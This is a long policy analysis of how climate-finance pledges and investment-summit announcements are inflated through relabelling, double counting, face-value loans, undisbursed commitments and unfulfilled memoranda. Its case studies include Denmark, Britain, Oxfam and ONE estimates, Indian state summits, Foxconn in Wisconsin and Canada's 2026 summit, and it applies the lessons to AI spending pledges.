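Danish state auditors examined a sample of 38 climate programmes that Denmark had supported between 2016 and 2018. They found that the foreign ministry had reported about 133 kroner of climate finance for every 100 that should have counted, according to CARE Denmark's *Creative Accounting* (2024).

The ministry had nevertheless followed the OECD's guidance. According to Development Initiatives, the audit's reviewers disagreed with the original tag on more than half of the project commitments, including some that should have had a climate tag but lacked one. Many of these mistakes would have cancelled out if they were random, so an overstatement of a third suggests that officials tended to give projects the benefit of the doubt. A sample of 38 Danish programmes can't establish the error for other countries, but CARE's own check of 111 adaptation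 projects from 26 donors and institutions produced a similar figure, 40%.

Britain promised £11.6 billion in climate finance and has moved towards that sum partly by reclassifying existing humanitarian and development aid, as Gibson describes in *How climate finance to help poor countries became a global shell game*. In 2023, while the pledge was still running, the government widened its definition of climate finance. Gabbatiss and colleagues report that an independent audit found this added £1.7 billion to projected spending without any new funds.

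Britain had been among the stricter donors, and the change brought it closer to other donors' practice. That is relevant when comparing countries, but it does not show whether Britain kept its pledge. If Britain ends up reporting exactly £11.6 billion, including the £1.7 billion, it will have delivered £9.9 billion under the earlier rules, a delivery ratio of 85%.

Relabelling is well documented in Denmark and Britain because their auditors looked for it, but larger donors may well do more of it. In 2022, Toetzke and colleagues sorted 1,500 aid projects by hand, trained a language model on them and used it to check donors' tags. In the results that Development Initiatives reproduces, the model found a climate link in 84% of the projects Britain had tagged as principally about climate and 78% of Denmark's, but in only 38% of France's and 19% of Japan's. Vague project descriptions probably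 lower all these figures.

### Additional to what?

Nobody can observe what donors would have spent without the pledge, so researchers test additionality by comparing actual spending with a baseline. *Keeping a Big Promise* compares eight possible baselines, but most of the debate is about three ideas.

One test counts climate finance as new only if it comes on top of aid worth 0.7% of national income, the target that most rich countries accepted decades before the Copenhagen summit. The argument for this test is that climate change adds to the costs of development, so climate finance should add to the aid already promised. Hattle applied the test to the $295 billion of public climate finance that 23 countries reported for 2011 to 2020 and found that only $20 billion, or 7%, met it.

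A more lenient test counts money as new if it exceeds what the donor gave in a past year, usually 2009. By this test, Hattle found that $141 billion of the same money, or 48%, was new. The choice of test can reverse how a country appears to have performed. All of Britain's climate finance passes the 2009 test, because its aid grew steadily over the decade, but almost none of it is above the line of 0.7% of national income. The Netherlands gave about $5 per inhabitant a year above the 0.7% line but nothing above its 2009 level, because its aid started high and then fell.

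Projected aid, meaning what a donor would have given under its existing plans, is the baseline closest to the definition of additionality. IIED's *Baseline for trust* proposed it as a short-term solution after Copenhagen, when contributors and developing countries could not agree on a baseline. A donor that makes its own projection after the pledge has a strong incentive to project low, so the projection needs to be on record beforehand.

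Even with 2009 as the agreed starting year, the share of climate finance that counts as new depends on the unit of measurement. Mitchell and Wickstead, researchers at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimated total climate finance for 2022 at $106.8 billion. Development and climate finance together had grown by $67.2 billion since 2009, so at most 63% of the climate finance could be new, or 66% after adjusting for inflation. But as a share of donors' national income, the combined total had fallen from 0.45% to 0.44%, so by that measure donors had made no additional effort.

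| Calculation | Money tested | Baseline | Share that could be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattle | Public climate finance, 2011–2020 | 0.7% of national income | 7% |
| Hattle | Public climate finance, 2011–2020 | 2009 level | 48% |
| Mitchell and colleagues | All climate finance, 2018 | 2009 level | 55% |
| Mitchell and Wickstead | All climate finance, 2022 | 2009 level | 63% |
| Mitchell and Wickstead | All climate finance, 2022 | 2009 share of national income | None |

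The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?* gives an even wider range for 2021, using a rougher calculation that covers only aid. Perhaps 90% of climate aid was additional when measured in real dollars, but none was when measured as a share of donors' national income.

The figures based on the 2009 level are upper limits, because they assume that every extra dollar since then went to climate, and much of it did not. In 2022, donors gave $18.8 billion in aid to Ukraine, and only about 2% of it had a climate tag. Without that money, the 63% would fall to roughly 45%. In totals for all donors, growth in one country's aid can also offset another's relabelling. Mitchell and colleagues found that in 2018 Japan reported over $9 billion of bilateral climate aid, though its bilateral aid had barely grown since 2009, and France reported $4 billion, though its aid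 had grown by just under $1 billion.

For a government's AI pledge, the budget from the year before the summit can serve as the baseline, as the 2009 level can for climate finance, provided that both years use the same definition of AI spending. The 0.7% test has no equivalent because governments have no long-standing target for spending on AI. Pledges about conduct raise a similar doubt about what is new, as when a company promises safety tests that it already runs.

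### Where the donors' defence holds

Donors reply that climate aims are now part of ordinary development work. An agency that builds a road today has to think about floods, and a tag that records this is informative, not deceptive. The officials whom Development Initiatives interviewed seemed to take accuracy seriously. Several said that their reviewers worked outside the ministries and were not responsible for meeting politicians' targets. Reviewers also challenged tags on projects without an explicit climate aim. The average match between donors' mitigation tags and the OECD's suggestions rose from 50% in 2010 to 74% in 2022.

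This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, and it explains part of the rise, since many projects from 2009 should have been tagged but weren't. It is also persuasive when officials have changed the project itself and count only the cost of the change, or only the parts that deal with climate, as Britain did in Bangladesh.

Diverting existing money to climate projects can still do some good. In *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*, Gabbatiss (2024) reports a distinction drawn by Ian Mitchell, who led the Center for Global Development's analysis: rebadging a project provides no climate finance, while diverting money takes it from other aims such as health or education. The article also reports Thwaites's reply that not every diversion is bad, because some of the money may have moved from fossil fuels to clean energy. Thwaites is right that the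 effect depends on where the money came from, but diverted money is still not additional.

The defence is much weaker for principal tags, because a donor using one claims that the project would not have happened without its climate aim. In 2022, nearly 40% of the spending with a principal tag for cutting emissions went to railways, which countries were building long before climate change was a concern. South Korea used the same tag for a $100 million loan to Colombia whose recorded purpose was Covid-19 control.

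It also fails when a project with a small climate benefit adds a large sum to the total. Merrick describes a World Bank transport scheme in Chad and Cameroon that is expected to spend $1,734 for each tonne of greenhouse gas it avoids. About $247 million of its cost counts as climate finance.

Better tagging cannot show that money is new. A donor that improves its tags could also apply the new standard to earlier years, and any growth that remained would be real growth in climate-related aid. When Development Initiatives did this for Britain, about four fifths of the reported increase disappeared.

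Governments have since replaced the old goal with one of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from a wider range of sources. Before they agreed on this, the Center for Global Development argued that even $200 billion would be a "no-ambition" target. Meanwhile, aid budgets are shrinking. Countries that have cut their aid since 2024, or plan to, provided 64% of bilateral climate finance in 2024, according to Rivera and colleagues. New pledges of public climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). If donors still report as much bilateral climate finance as before, the most likely explanation will be that they relabelled or diverted existing aid.

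## Double counting, loans at face value and undisbursed sums in climate finance

Official climate finance can look larger than the help poorer countries receive for reasons other than relabelling. The OECD's total for 2024, $136.7 billion, includes private investment, counts loans at face value and mostly records money when donors commit it. The "true value" was between $33 billion and $45 billion, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* (2026).

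Double counting probably explains little of this difference, because the OECD has rules against it. It is a bigger problem when people add up announcements themselves, as they often have to after a summit.

### How a €100 million project becomes €240 million

Double counting means counting the same money in more than one total, donor's account or year's announcement. Suppose a solar plant costs €100 million. A government pays €20 million into a development bank's core budget. The bank adds €30 million of its own and lends the plant €50 million, and a private company invests the remaining €50 million.

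| Announcement | Amount | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Government contributes to the bank | €20m | €20m |
| Bank lends to the plant | €50m | €30m |
| Company invests in the plant | €50m | €50m |
| Government takes credit for attracting the company | €50m | None |
| Government lists its contribution again under its aid target | €20m | None |
| Bank announces the loan again a year later, at the signing | €50m | None |
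| Total | €240m | €100m |

All six announcements can be accurate, even though they add up to more than twice the cost of the plant. Some of the investments behind France's €109 billion for AI also reappeared in later announcements.

Counting money both when it enters a multilateral institution and when it leaves would greatly inflate the total. Donor governments paid $61.8 billion into these institutions in 2023, and the institutions paid out $93.9 billion in aid, according to *Restoring trust in the climate finance regime* (2026), a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Adding the two would give $155.7 billion.

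### Who gets credit for shared projects

The OECD avoids this by counting a development bank's money only when the bank pays it out, so the government's €20 million is counted as part of the bank's €50 million loan. It then credits developed countries with a share of the bank's lending, based on what they have contributed and, for some banks, on the bank's capacity to borrow on capital markets. According to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*, the share is 100% for the European Investment Bank, 61.2% for the African Development Bank and 28.6% for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

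Under a separate rule for private investment, public institutions that back the same project may each report only part of the private money. That part depends on the institution's role, such as arranging the loan, and on how much risk it takes. Public agencies in the project's own country are also credited with a share. The government and the bank therefore cannot both claim the company's full €50 million.

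If developed countries' share of the bank in the example is 70%, and the bank alone attracted the company, the OECD would count €35 million of the loan and €35 million of the private investment, for a total of €70 million. The other €30 million is attributable to the developing countries that own the rest of the bank.

In 2024, these shares reduced the development banks' climate finance from $71.3 billion to the $50.5 billion that counted towards the $100 billion goal. All the banks' climate finance will count towards the new goal of $300 billion a year, as Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, the method paper behind Oxfam's estimate. Under this looser rule, the 2024 total would have been $20.8 billion higher with no extra lending.

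### One project, two promises

The OECD's rules do not stop a donor from counting the same grant towards both its aid target and its climate goal, so UNCTAD calls most climate finance "double-counted by definition". In 2020, about 18% of the climate finance that developed countries reported to the UN fell outside the definition of aid, so up to 82% could count twice. Double counting makes donors look more generous to anyone who adds their aid and climate promises together, but it does not inflate the climate total itself.

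UNCTAD proposes counting money towards only one of the two targets. Donors would divide a mixed project between them. If a €50 million water system is 40% about climate, the donor would report €20 million as climate finance and €30 million as other aid. At present it can report €20 million as climate finance and the full €50 million as aid. The percentages would be rough, but UNCTAD argues that they would be at least as consistent as today's climate tags. It also suggests an agreed list of what can and cannot count as climate finance.

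It also proposes sending more money through dedicated institutions such as the Green Climate Fund, which would keep climate money visibly separate. These institutions paid out only about $1.6 billion to projects in 2023. Donors could also avoid the overlap by using only loans too expensive to qualify as aid, but UNCTAD warns that this would worsen poor countries' debts.

UNCTAD concedes that banning double counting would be politically very difficult, since donors want to keep the definition flexible. Dividing projects by percentage seems the easiest part to copy elsewhere. A government that funds a computing centre under both a science strategy and an AI strategy could publish the percentage it counts towards each, with the two adding up to 100%.

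Double counting can also make a decline look smaller. Many projects aim both to cut emissions and to help people adapt to a warmer climate. Rivera and colleagues compared new commitments by France, Germany and Japan in 2021–2022 with those in 2023–2024. When they counted each project once, adaptation finance fell by 31%. When they counted projects with both aims in full under both mitigation and adaptation, as the OECD does, it fell by 15%.

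### What a loan costs the lender

A $100 million loan counts as $100 million toward the $100 billion goal, the same as a grant, even if the borrower repays all of it with interest. Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

The grant equivalent is the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. One calculates it in two steps:

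- Grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ amount lent)
- Grant equivalent = amount lent × grant element

A loan's present value is what its future repayments are worth today. It is lower than their sum because the lender has to wait for the money and might not get it back. The discount rate determines how much lower it is.

Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1% interest. The borrower pays $1 million a year and repays the $100 million at the end. If the government's own borrowing costs and the risk of default justify a discount rate of 4%, the ten interest payments are worth $8.1 million today and the final repayment $67.6 million. Together they are worth $75.7 million, so the gift portion of the loan is $24.3 million.

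| Interest on a $100m loan | Counted at face value | Grant equivalent at a 4% discount rate | Grant equivalent at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100m | $24.3m | $42.1m |
| 4% | $100m | $0 | $21.1m |
| 5% | $100m | −$8.1m | $14.0m |

At a 4% discount rate, the lender can expect to profit from the 5% loan. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that the European Investment Bank's climate loans at near-market rates in 2024 were also profitable on this measure, with a grant element of −20.5%.

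The main technical dispute is over the discount rate. In its aid statistics, which already use grant equivalents, the OECD applies fixed rates of 6%, 7% or 9%, depending on how poor the borrowing country is. Kowalzig and colleagues use the lender's actual borrowing costs plus up to three percentage points for default risk. For Japan's cheaper loans in 2024, the OECD's method gives a grant element of 69.7% and theirs gives 41.9%.

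The grant equivalent measures what the lender gives up, which can differ greatly from what the borrower gains. A country that would otherwise borrow at 10% saves about $31 million, in present value, by taking the $100 million loan at 5%, even though the lender makes a profit. The loan also pays for $100 million of wind turbines or flood defences, so face value is a reasonable measure of the money available for projects, though a poor measure of generosity. UNCTAD notes that Kenya's government counts climate loans as domestic spending because it has to repay them.

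Face value also makes it hard to compare donors. In 2020, grants made up 80% of Britain's climate finance but only 14% of Japan's.

### Oxfam's estimate for 2024

Governments reported $137 billion in climate finance for 2024. Of this, $106 billion was public finance, including $69 billion in loans. In July 2026, Oxfam put the "true value" at $33 billion to $45 billion and said that governments had overstated their climate finance by around $100 billion.

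| Compared with | Share that remains | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| The full $137 billion | 24–33% | 67–76% |
| The $106 billion of public finance | 31–42% | 58–69% |

The comparison with public finance is fairer for judging how much governments gave. The other $31 billion of the $137 billion total is private investment, which Oxfam sensibly values at zero because it is not assistance from governments. But this means that nearly a third of the supposed $100 billion overstatement is money that governments claimed to have attracted rather than given. The comparison with the full total is still useful for correcting a politician who presents all of it as aid from rich countries.

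Apart from how they value loans, Kowalzig and colleagues also reduce the value of government projects that are only partly about climate, which accounts for part of the remaining gap. They don't do this for the development banks, so the banks' figures show the effect of loan valuation alone. The banks' $50.5 billion falls to between $9.9 billion and $11.3 billion, about a fifth of the original amount. Money that governments gave directly keeps up to 64% of its reported value, since more of it consists of grants and cheap loans.

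The estimate also counts export credits, guarantees and purchases of company shares as zero, because governments expect them to pay for themselves. Some won't, so this probably understates the cost to governments a little. The discount rate is disputed, but with the OECD's fixed rates the 2024 estimate would be $36.6 billion to $49.3 billion, still less than half of public finance.

Oxfam compares its $100 billion figure with an overstatement of $88 billion in 2022. Kowalzig and colleagues say the two years are not strictly comparable because they have since changed how they value development bank loans, so the increase is weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

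### Why payments lag behind commitments

A firm commitment covers a whole project, which may run for years. The donor records the full amount when it signs, so that year's total includes money that nobody has received.

Suppose donors pay for every project in five equal yearly instalments, starting in the year they sign. If they sign €100 million of projects every year, payments reach €100 million a year by the fifth year. But if commitments keep growing by 10% a year, each year's payments come to only 83% of that year's commitments, even when donors pay every instalment on time. If donors also cancel a tenth of the projects before paying anything, the figure drops to 75%, and about 60% of that shortfall is money they will pay in later years.

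In 2023 the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, announced a "$343 billion black hole" in the climate finance reported for 2013 to 2021. According to its *New Data Exposes $343 Billion Black Hole In Reported Climate Finance*, two thirds of the commitments were "never reported as disbursed or didn't have much to do with climate". The total combines two problems that are easily confused. About $115 billion had gone to projects with little connection to climate, which is a labelling problem. The other $228 billion, roughly two fifths of the commitments, had no recorded payment.

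Even this smaller sum was not all unpaid. Donors that signed agreements in 2021 still had years of instalments ahead. The ONE Campaign's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* (2023) also acknowledges that, for some banks, its researchers could not match every project to payment records. The claim was accurate as worded, but it does not show that donors failed to pay two thirds of what they had committed.

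### Where the missing $41 billion went

The 2026 edition of ONE's *Climate Finance Files* separates the causes much better. Rivera and colleagues used record-linking software to match commitments with payments, then checked the matches against the development banks' own data. They traced $60.4 billion in payments for 2024, which is $41 billion less than the public finance in the OECD's total.

| Part of the gap | Amount | Likely explanation |
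|---|---|---|
| Finance that donors' and banks' own project records do not show | $11.9bn | Missing records |
| Payments expected in later years | $13–16bn | Not yet due |
| Other commitments, mostly with no linked payment | $13–16bn | Unpaid or badly recorded |

The researchers looked up the 50 largest of these unlinked commitments from 2013 to 2019, worth $9.2 billion. Donors had paid about a fifth of this money in full and another 22% in part. Almost a fifth belonged to projects that donors had cancelled or that never took effect. Borrowers had not drawn most of another 13% by the end of 2024, and the records did not show what had happened to the rest.

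If the same pattern held for the 2024 commitments, cancelled projects would explain only about $3 billion of the $41 billion gap. That is a rough guess based on old and unusually large projects, but it suggests that slow payment and poor records account for far more of the gap than cancellation does.

Payments in 2024 were 59% of reported public finance, or about 64% including an estimate for four banks that don't publish project payments. Neither figure is a true delivery ratio, because much of what donors paid in 2024 was for projects they had signed in earlier years, while the OECD's total consists mostly of new commitments.

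One peer-reviewed study gives a much lower figure for a narrower group of projects. *Quantifying international public finance for climate change adaptation in Africa* (Savvidou, Atteridge and colleagues, *Climate Policy*) examined adaptation finance for African countries between 2014 and 2018. Disbursements came to 46% of commitments, compared with 96% for all development finance in Africa.

Late payments and poor records affect ordinary aid too, yet its ratio was close to 100%. Fast growth in adaptation finance could explain part of its lower ratio. But commitments in the five-instalment example would have to grow by about two thirds every year to bring the ratio down to 46%. Unless adaptation projects take much longer to pay out, many of them probably did have trouble spending the money.

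Some money is hard to trace even after a bank has spent it. The World Bank calculates a project's climate share when it approves the project, and Oxfam found that nobody checked whether the reported share changed as the project went on. Oxfam estimated that the bank's climate finance for 2017 to 2023 could be off by $24 billion to $41 billion, assuming that the climate parts of projects changed as often as the rest. News coverage emphasised the upper figure, as in ICIJ's *Oxfam says $41 billion of the World Bank's climate spending effectively unaccounted* (2024). But Oxfam found no evidence of systematic overspending or underspending and had no reason to think any money was missing, so this gap in the records should not count as non-payment.

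### The OECD's defence

The OECD describes its method as a "robust accounting framework" consistent with the reporting rules governments adopted under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Its critics largely accept this. Kowalzig and colleagues write that their results do not mean the official figures are wrong. The treaty's rules invite countries to report grant equivalents but do not require it, because developed countries resisted a requirement.

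Counting commitments also makes practical sense because they show what donors decided in a given year, and payment records are too patchy to replace them. Even commitment data can take three to four years to appear under the UN's reporting rules, so the OECD asks governments for advance data. It had to estimate one provider's direct climate finance for 2023 and 2024. It does not expect to have data for 2025, the last year of the $100 billion goal, before 2027.

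The OECD's total is therefore a good measure of whether rich countries met the goal under the rules they had agreed, but a poor measure of how much they gave, or even of whether they were giving more. Argueta Tejeda (2026), in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, argues that private finance and development banks drove the recent growth, and the figures support this. Between 2023 and 2024 the total rose by $3.9 billion, although governments' direct public finance fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion. Private investment rose by $7.7 billion, more than offsetting the fall.

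ONE's $41 billion gap and Oxfam's $92–104 billion gap overlap, because a loan that a donor has committed but not yet paid out appears in both. Subtracting both from the official total of $137 billion would therefore deduct some of the same money twice, leaving at most $4 billion and possibly a negative total.

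## How often investments announced at business summits are made

Most of the money announced at AI summits, both in Paris and in New Delhi, is private investment that companies hope to profit from, so the record of aid pledges is an imperfect guide to how much will be delivered. A donor gets no money back from a grant and may be tempted to pay late, whereas a company will pay willingly if its project still looks profitable and will usually drop the project if it doesn't.

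Business summits, where governments collect investment promises from companies, are a closer match to AI summits, but there are few good counts of how much of the promised investment was made. Some of the best are for Indian states, and in five of these, between 7% and 44% of the pledged money had arrived. For clean-technology factories that Chinese companies announced abroad, the share was about half.

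### Where large projects fail

A data centre or factory usually passes through eight stages, though companies often work on several at once and the order varies.

| Stage | What the company has | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | A signed statement of intent | The signer has no money or no serious plan |
| Site | Land it owns or leases | Disputes or slow land transfers |
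| Permit | Planning and environmental approval | Refusal, or a court challenge |
| Grid connection | An agreed date and amount of power | Years of waiting for new lines |
| Financing | Loans and shareholders' money | Lenders want to see paying customers first |
| Final investment decision | The board's approval to spend | Expected profits have fallen |
| Construction | A partly built plant | Cost overruns or bankruptcy |
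| Operation | A working plant | Weak demand, so later phases never follow |

A company has less reason to cancel a project as it spends more on it, because finishing costs less. Suppose a data centre will cost €1 billion, and the company has spent €30 million on land and design when its board meets to make the final investment decision. If the company now expects the finished centre to be worth only €900 million, it should cancel, because finishing would cost another €970 million. If it learns this after spending €600 million, it should finish, because another €400 million buys a centre worth €900 million. Most cancellations should therefore come before the final investment decision.

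Bad news of this kind also affects many companies at once. If demand for AI computing falls, dozens of planned data centres may become unprofitable in the same year, so a forecast based on the average from good years could be badly wrong.

Governments rarely publish the stage at which projects failed, but some cases from the Indian state of Karnataka fit this pattern. In 2022, companies signed memoranda with the state for ₹2.4 trillion of green hydrogen plants (₹1 trillion is about $11 billion). In ThePrint's *Karnataka draws Rs 6 lakh cr at investors’ meet* (2025), the state's industries minister, M.B. Patil, admitted that Karnataka lacked the infrastructure for the plants and lost about ₹2 trillion of the investment. He also said the state "can't say no" when a company offers to sign a memorandum.

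Land problems stopped other projects. Between 2013 and 2019, Karnataka approved 142 proposals under a section of its land reform law, and more than 90 never started. Official approval was also weak evidence that a project had financing. In December 2020, a state committee approved two projects worth ₹206 billion whose backer had no funds and planned to raise them after signing.

### What arrived after Indian investor summits

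Some Indian states have held investor summits for more than two decades, long enough to check whether the announced investments were made. The Karnataka figures come from ThePrint, and the Tamil Nadu figures come from officials who spoke to The Hindu. Madhyamam's *Over 55% renewable energy MoUs signed in Vibrant Gujarat investors summits dropped* reports official figures for Gujarat, which cover only renewable energy.

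| Summit | Pledged | Arrived | Share | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka, 2000 | ₹0.27tn | ₹0.12tn | 44% | By 2022 |
| Karnataka, 2010 | ₹3.94tn | ₹0.55tn | 14% | By 2025 |
| Karnataka, 2012 | ₹6.77tn | ₹0.61tn | 9% | By 2025 |
| Tamil Nadu, 2019 | ₹2.68tn | ₹1.01tn | 38% | About four years later |
| Gujarat, 2003–2017, renewable energy | ₹5.48tn | ₹0.40tn | 7% | After the 2017 summit |

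Companies pledged 25 times as much investment in Karnataka in 2012 as in 2000, but the amount invested rose only about fivefold, before adjusting for inflation. A record total at a summit may therefore be a reason to expect a smaller share of the pledges to be delivered.

Politicians supplied some of these numbers, often about their predecessors. In a 2022 speech, Karnataka's chief minister gave the figures for 2000 and said that no government would normally reveal them. The 2022 summit produced ₹9.8 trillion in memoranda, of which the state had already cleared 29%. Much of the green hydrogen investment announced that year later fell through.

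### Why official success rates are higher

Governments usually report much higher rates for their own summits. In January 2017, Gujarat claimed that 66% of the 51,738 memoranda from its first seven summits had led to projects that were complete or under way. In *Gujarat Summit numbers do not add up*, Das and Umarji compared the state's pledges with central government data. Three summits between 2011 and 2016 attracted pledges of ₹57.83 trillion. Over the same period, companies carried out ₹1.16 trillion of the industrial projects they had registered with the central government in Gujarat, equal to 2% of the pledges. The figure for neighbouring Maharashtra, which did not hold a summit of its own, was ₹1.01 trillion.

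The 2% figure almost certainly understates the share of promised investment that was made. The register mainly covers manufacturing, so it omits many power, property and service projects, and companies that signed in 2015 had had less than two years to build. The comparison with Maharashtra casts more doubt on the value of the summits, because it suggests that Gujarat might have received much of its investment without them.

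Gujarat's high rate depends partly on counting memoranda instead of money. By a later count, the state had signed 75,362 memoranda and claimed that 70% had led to projects. Gujarat Samachar's *What picture do the investment figures paint for the Vibrant Gujarat Summit?* reports that at least 20,000 of the memoranda were education agreements involving no investment. If officials counted all of those as successes, they made up over a third of the claimed successes. The newspaper also reports that companies had dropped about 35% of the memoranda and not started another 20%. At most 45% could then have succeeded, so the state's figures contradict each other unless they cover different sets of projects.

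Counting memoranda tends to give a higher completion rate than counting money, partly because small projects are often easier to finish than large ones. Of the 147 memoranda that Tamil Nadu's industries department signed in 2019, 96 (65%) had led to commercial production about four years later, but only 38% of the money pledged at the whole summit had arrived. Companies also tend to invest in phases, so a factory can be in production before its owner has spent all it pledged.

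"Conversion" can refer to nearly any stage of a project. DT Next's *TN’s 72% MoU conversion beats nation’s 25-30% rate, says Minister TRB Rajaa* reports a claim by TRB Rajaa, then Tamil Nadu's industries minister, that the state converted 72% of its memoranda into investments, against a national average of 25–30%. In February 2026, Rajaa raised the figure to 82.52%, or 530 of 631 memoranda, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), though 530 of 631 is 84%. At the same event, officials gave a wider count, in which 867 of 1,179 projects had reached "advanced stages" but only 35% were operating, according to Particle.news' *Tamil Nadu Claims 73.5% MoU Conversion as Growth Outpaces India*. DT Next also reported a rival party politician's claim that only 1.8% of the ₹9.74 trillion announced at a summit in Chennai had materialised.

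The 35% figure is the most useful of these numbers because outsiders can check whether a factory is operating. It may well rise, since many of the memoranda were recent.

Rajaa was much less generous to the previous government, saying that only ₹0.86 trillion (33%) had arrived from its 2015 and 2019 summits together, according to DT Next. That is less than the ₹1.01 trillion officials had counted for 2019 alone. Rajaa's total covered 197 memoranda from the two summits, whereas the officials' covered 304 from 2019, so he had probably left many out.

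Some claims of delivery are made too soon for the investment to be finished. Karnataka's 2025 summit produced pledges of ₹10.27 trillion, and 11 months later Patil said that ₹4.71 trillion (roughly $50 billion), or 46%, had become actual investment, Deccan Herald reported. Companies could hardly have spent that much on new plants in under a year. The minister's figures covered investments "received and cleared", so they probably include projects that the state had merely approved. The rates still differed usefully by sector, at 57% for manufacturing, 33% for renewable energy and 19% for infrastructure. AI data centres need large amounts of power and new grid connections, so the two lower rates may be the better comparison.

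Companies proposed investments of ₹33.5 trillion at Uttar Pradesh's 2023 summit. By May of that year, officials had shortlisted projects worth ₹7.86 trillion, or 23% of the total, for a ground-breaking ceremony, according to the state's investment agency, Invest UP (2023). The shortlisted projects were still several stages away from operating.

Despite this, states are just as eager as before to sign memoranda. Gujarat recently signed 21 worth ₹276 billion in a single day and holds its next summit in January 2027, according to Webindia123's *Gujarat signs 21 MoUs worth Rs 27,600 crore* (2026).

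### Announced and actual foreign investment

Individual companies' plans for foreign factories have a better record than the totals from most of these summits. Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies have completed about $85 billion, or 49%, of the $173 billion of clean-technology plants they have announced abroad since 2014 (E&E News, *China isn't building as many foreign clean tech plants as it promised*). The final share will be higher if companies finish the plants still under construction.

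Foreign companies investing in China did somewhat better. *Words vs. actions* (Hornstein, 2017) found that they fulfilled an average of 59% of their pledges within two years. These pledges were contracted investments, which are further along than summit announcements. The measure divides the investment that arrives in a year by the average amount contracted in that year and the year before. It does not track individual projects, so some of the arriving money may come from older contracts.

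Popular statistics on foreign investment don't show how often companies make the investments they announce. UNCTAD publishes the value of greenfield projects, which are plants built from scratch, but it counts them when companies announce them. The total for developing economies rose by 20% in 2023, to $749 billion, but that doesn't show whether companies built more.

Foreign direct investment in the United States fell by 14% in 2024, to $151 billion, despite large announcements by companies such as TSMC and Hyundai, according to *Big Announcements, Small Results* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. This is weak evidence of broken promises, because factories take years to build and the total also includes takeovers of existing companies.

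Between the start of 2025 and May, companies and countries pledged to invest over $6 trillion in the United States. *A Multitrillion-Dollar Wave of Investment* (Brown, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimated the specific projects would add $30 billion to $135 billion a year to the country's output over the next few years. The upper figure would total $540 billion over four years, or 9% of $6 trillion. That percentage is not the share of pledges delivered, because imported equipment counts as investment but doesn't add to output. Goldman Sachs also concluded that most companies with big announcements had mostly repackaged existing plans, so even full delivery would bring little additional investment.

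The share of announced data centres that are completed would be a better guide to AI pledges than any of these figures, but good counts are hard to find. Developers can also seek land and power in several places for a single data centre, so a list of proposals would overstate the number of real projects.

Without such a count, the evidence supports only a wide range. If a summit total consists mostly of memoranda, plausibly 7% to 44% of the money will be invested. For a specific plant announced by an established company, about a 50% chance of it being built seems a fairer starting point. A large technology company with cash and customers is much more likely to build than an Indian signatory with neither, but it may still be unable to get enough power from the grid.

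### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In July 2017, the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion over four years in a display factory in Wisconsin. The company said it would create 3,000 jobs "with the potential to grow to 13,000", according to Fortune (2017). Seven states had competed for the investment, and Wisconsin's governor offered $3 billion in incentives. The state funding later grew to as much as $4.8 billion.

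Foxconn never built the factory it had described. In 2021, it renegotiated its deal with Wisconsin (Fortune, 2022). The results come from the state's economic development agency (WEDC, 2025), which checks them before awarding tax credits.

| | Original plan | 2021 contract, by end of 2025 | Verified by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10bn | $672m | $717m |
| Jobs | 3,000, possibly 13,000 | 1,454 | 1,242 |
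| State incentives | Up to $4.8bn | Up to $80m | $62.9m earned |

Foxconn had delivered 7% of the original investment but 107% of the revised one. It had created 10% of the well-known 13,000 jobs, 41% of the 3,000 that the company had stated more firmly, and 85% of the revised target, with a year left to meet it. A tracker that replaced the old target with the new one would record one of the best-known failures of its kind as a near success.

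The state lost much less than the headline figure because it had tied its tax credits to results. But incentives tied to jobs can also distort hiring. In 2020, *The Verge* reported that Foxconn employed hundreds of people at the site, some of whom did not know what their jobs were. According to *Fortune*, this implied that the company had hired them to qualify for payments.

In November 2025, Foxconn agreed to invest another $569 million, partly because of demand for data infrastructure. If it meets the new targets, it will have invested $1.2 billion and created 2,616 jobs by the end of 2029. The $1.2 billion would be 12% of what it originally promised to invest, eight years after the original deadline.

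Microsoft has bought more than 1,000 acres originally meant for Foxconn and plans at least four data centres there, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The area may well receive billions of dollars of investment. Microsoft's spending doesn't count towards Foxconn's delivery ratio, but anyone judging whether the town benefited would have to include it.

Foxconn's shortfall was unusually large, but other companies in Wisconsin often missed their targets too. The campaign group Citizen Action of Wisconsin found that 203 of 337 companies (60%) had missed their job goals at least three years after receiving job-creation tax credits from the state, according to Urban Milwaukee's *WEDC's Poor Jobs Accountability Record Makes Foxconn Deal a Scandal*. These companies had formal agreements with the state, so a formal agreement doesn't guarantee that a company will meet its job targets.

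### How Canada reached C$500 billion

Canada's government held its first investment summit in Toronto in September 2026 and announced that it had "mobilised" nearly C$500 billion. *Canada says its investment summit mobilised nearly C$500bn* (Mercer, 2026) describes some of the promises that the government highlighted.

| Promise | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada, AI data centres in Saskatchewan | C$52.5bn | A company's building plan |
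| Power Sustainable, infrastructure | Over C$10bn | Its own investment plus money it hopes to attract |
| Sun Life, technology, energy and transport | C$5bn | An investment plan over five years |
| Radical Ventures, Canadian AI companies | C$4bn | A planned investment fund |
| Business Development Bank of Canada, defence technology | C$0.7bn | Public money, most of it for investment funds |
| Canada Growth Fund, a mine in Ontario | C$0.14bn | Public money for a specific project |

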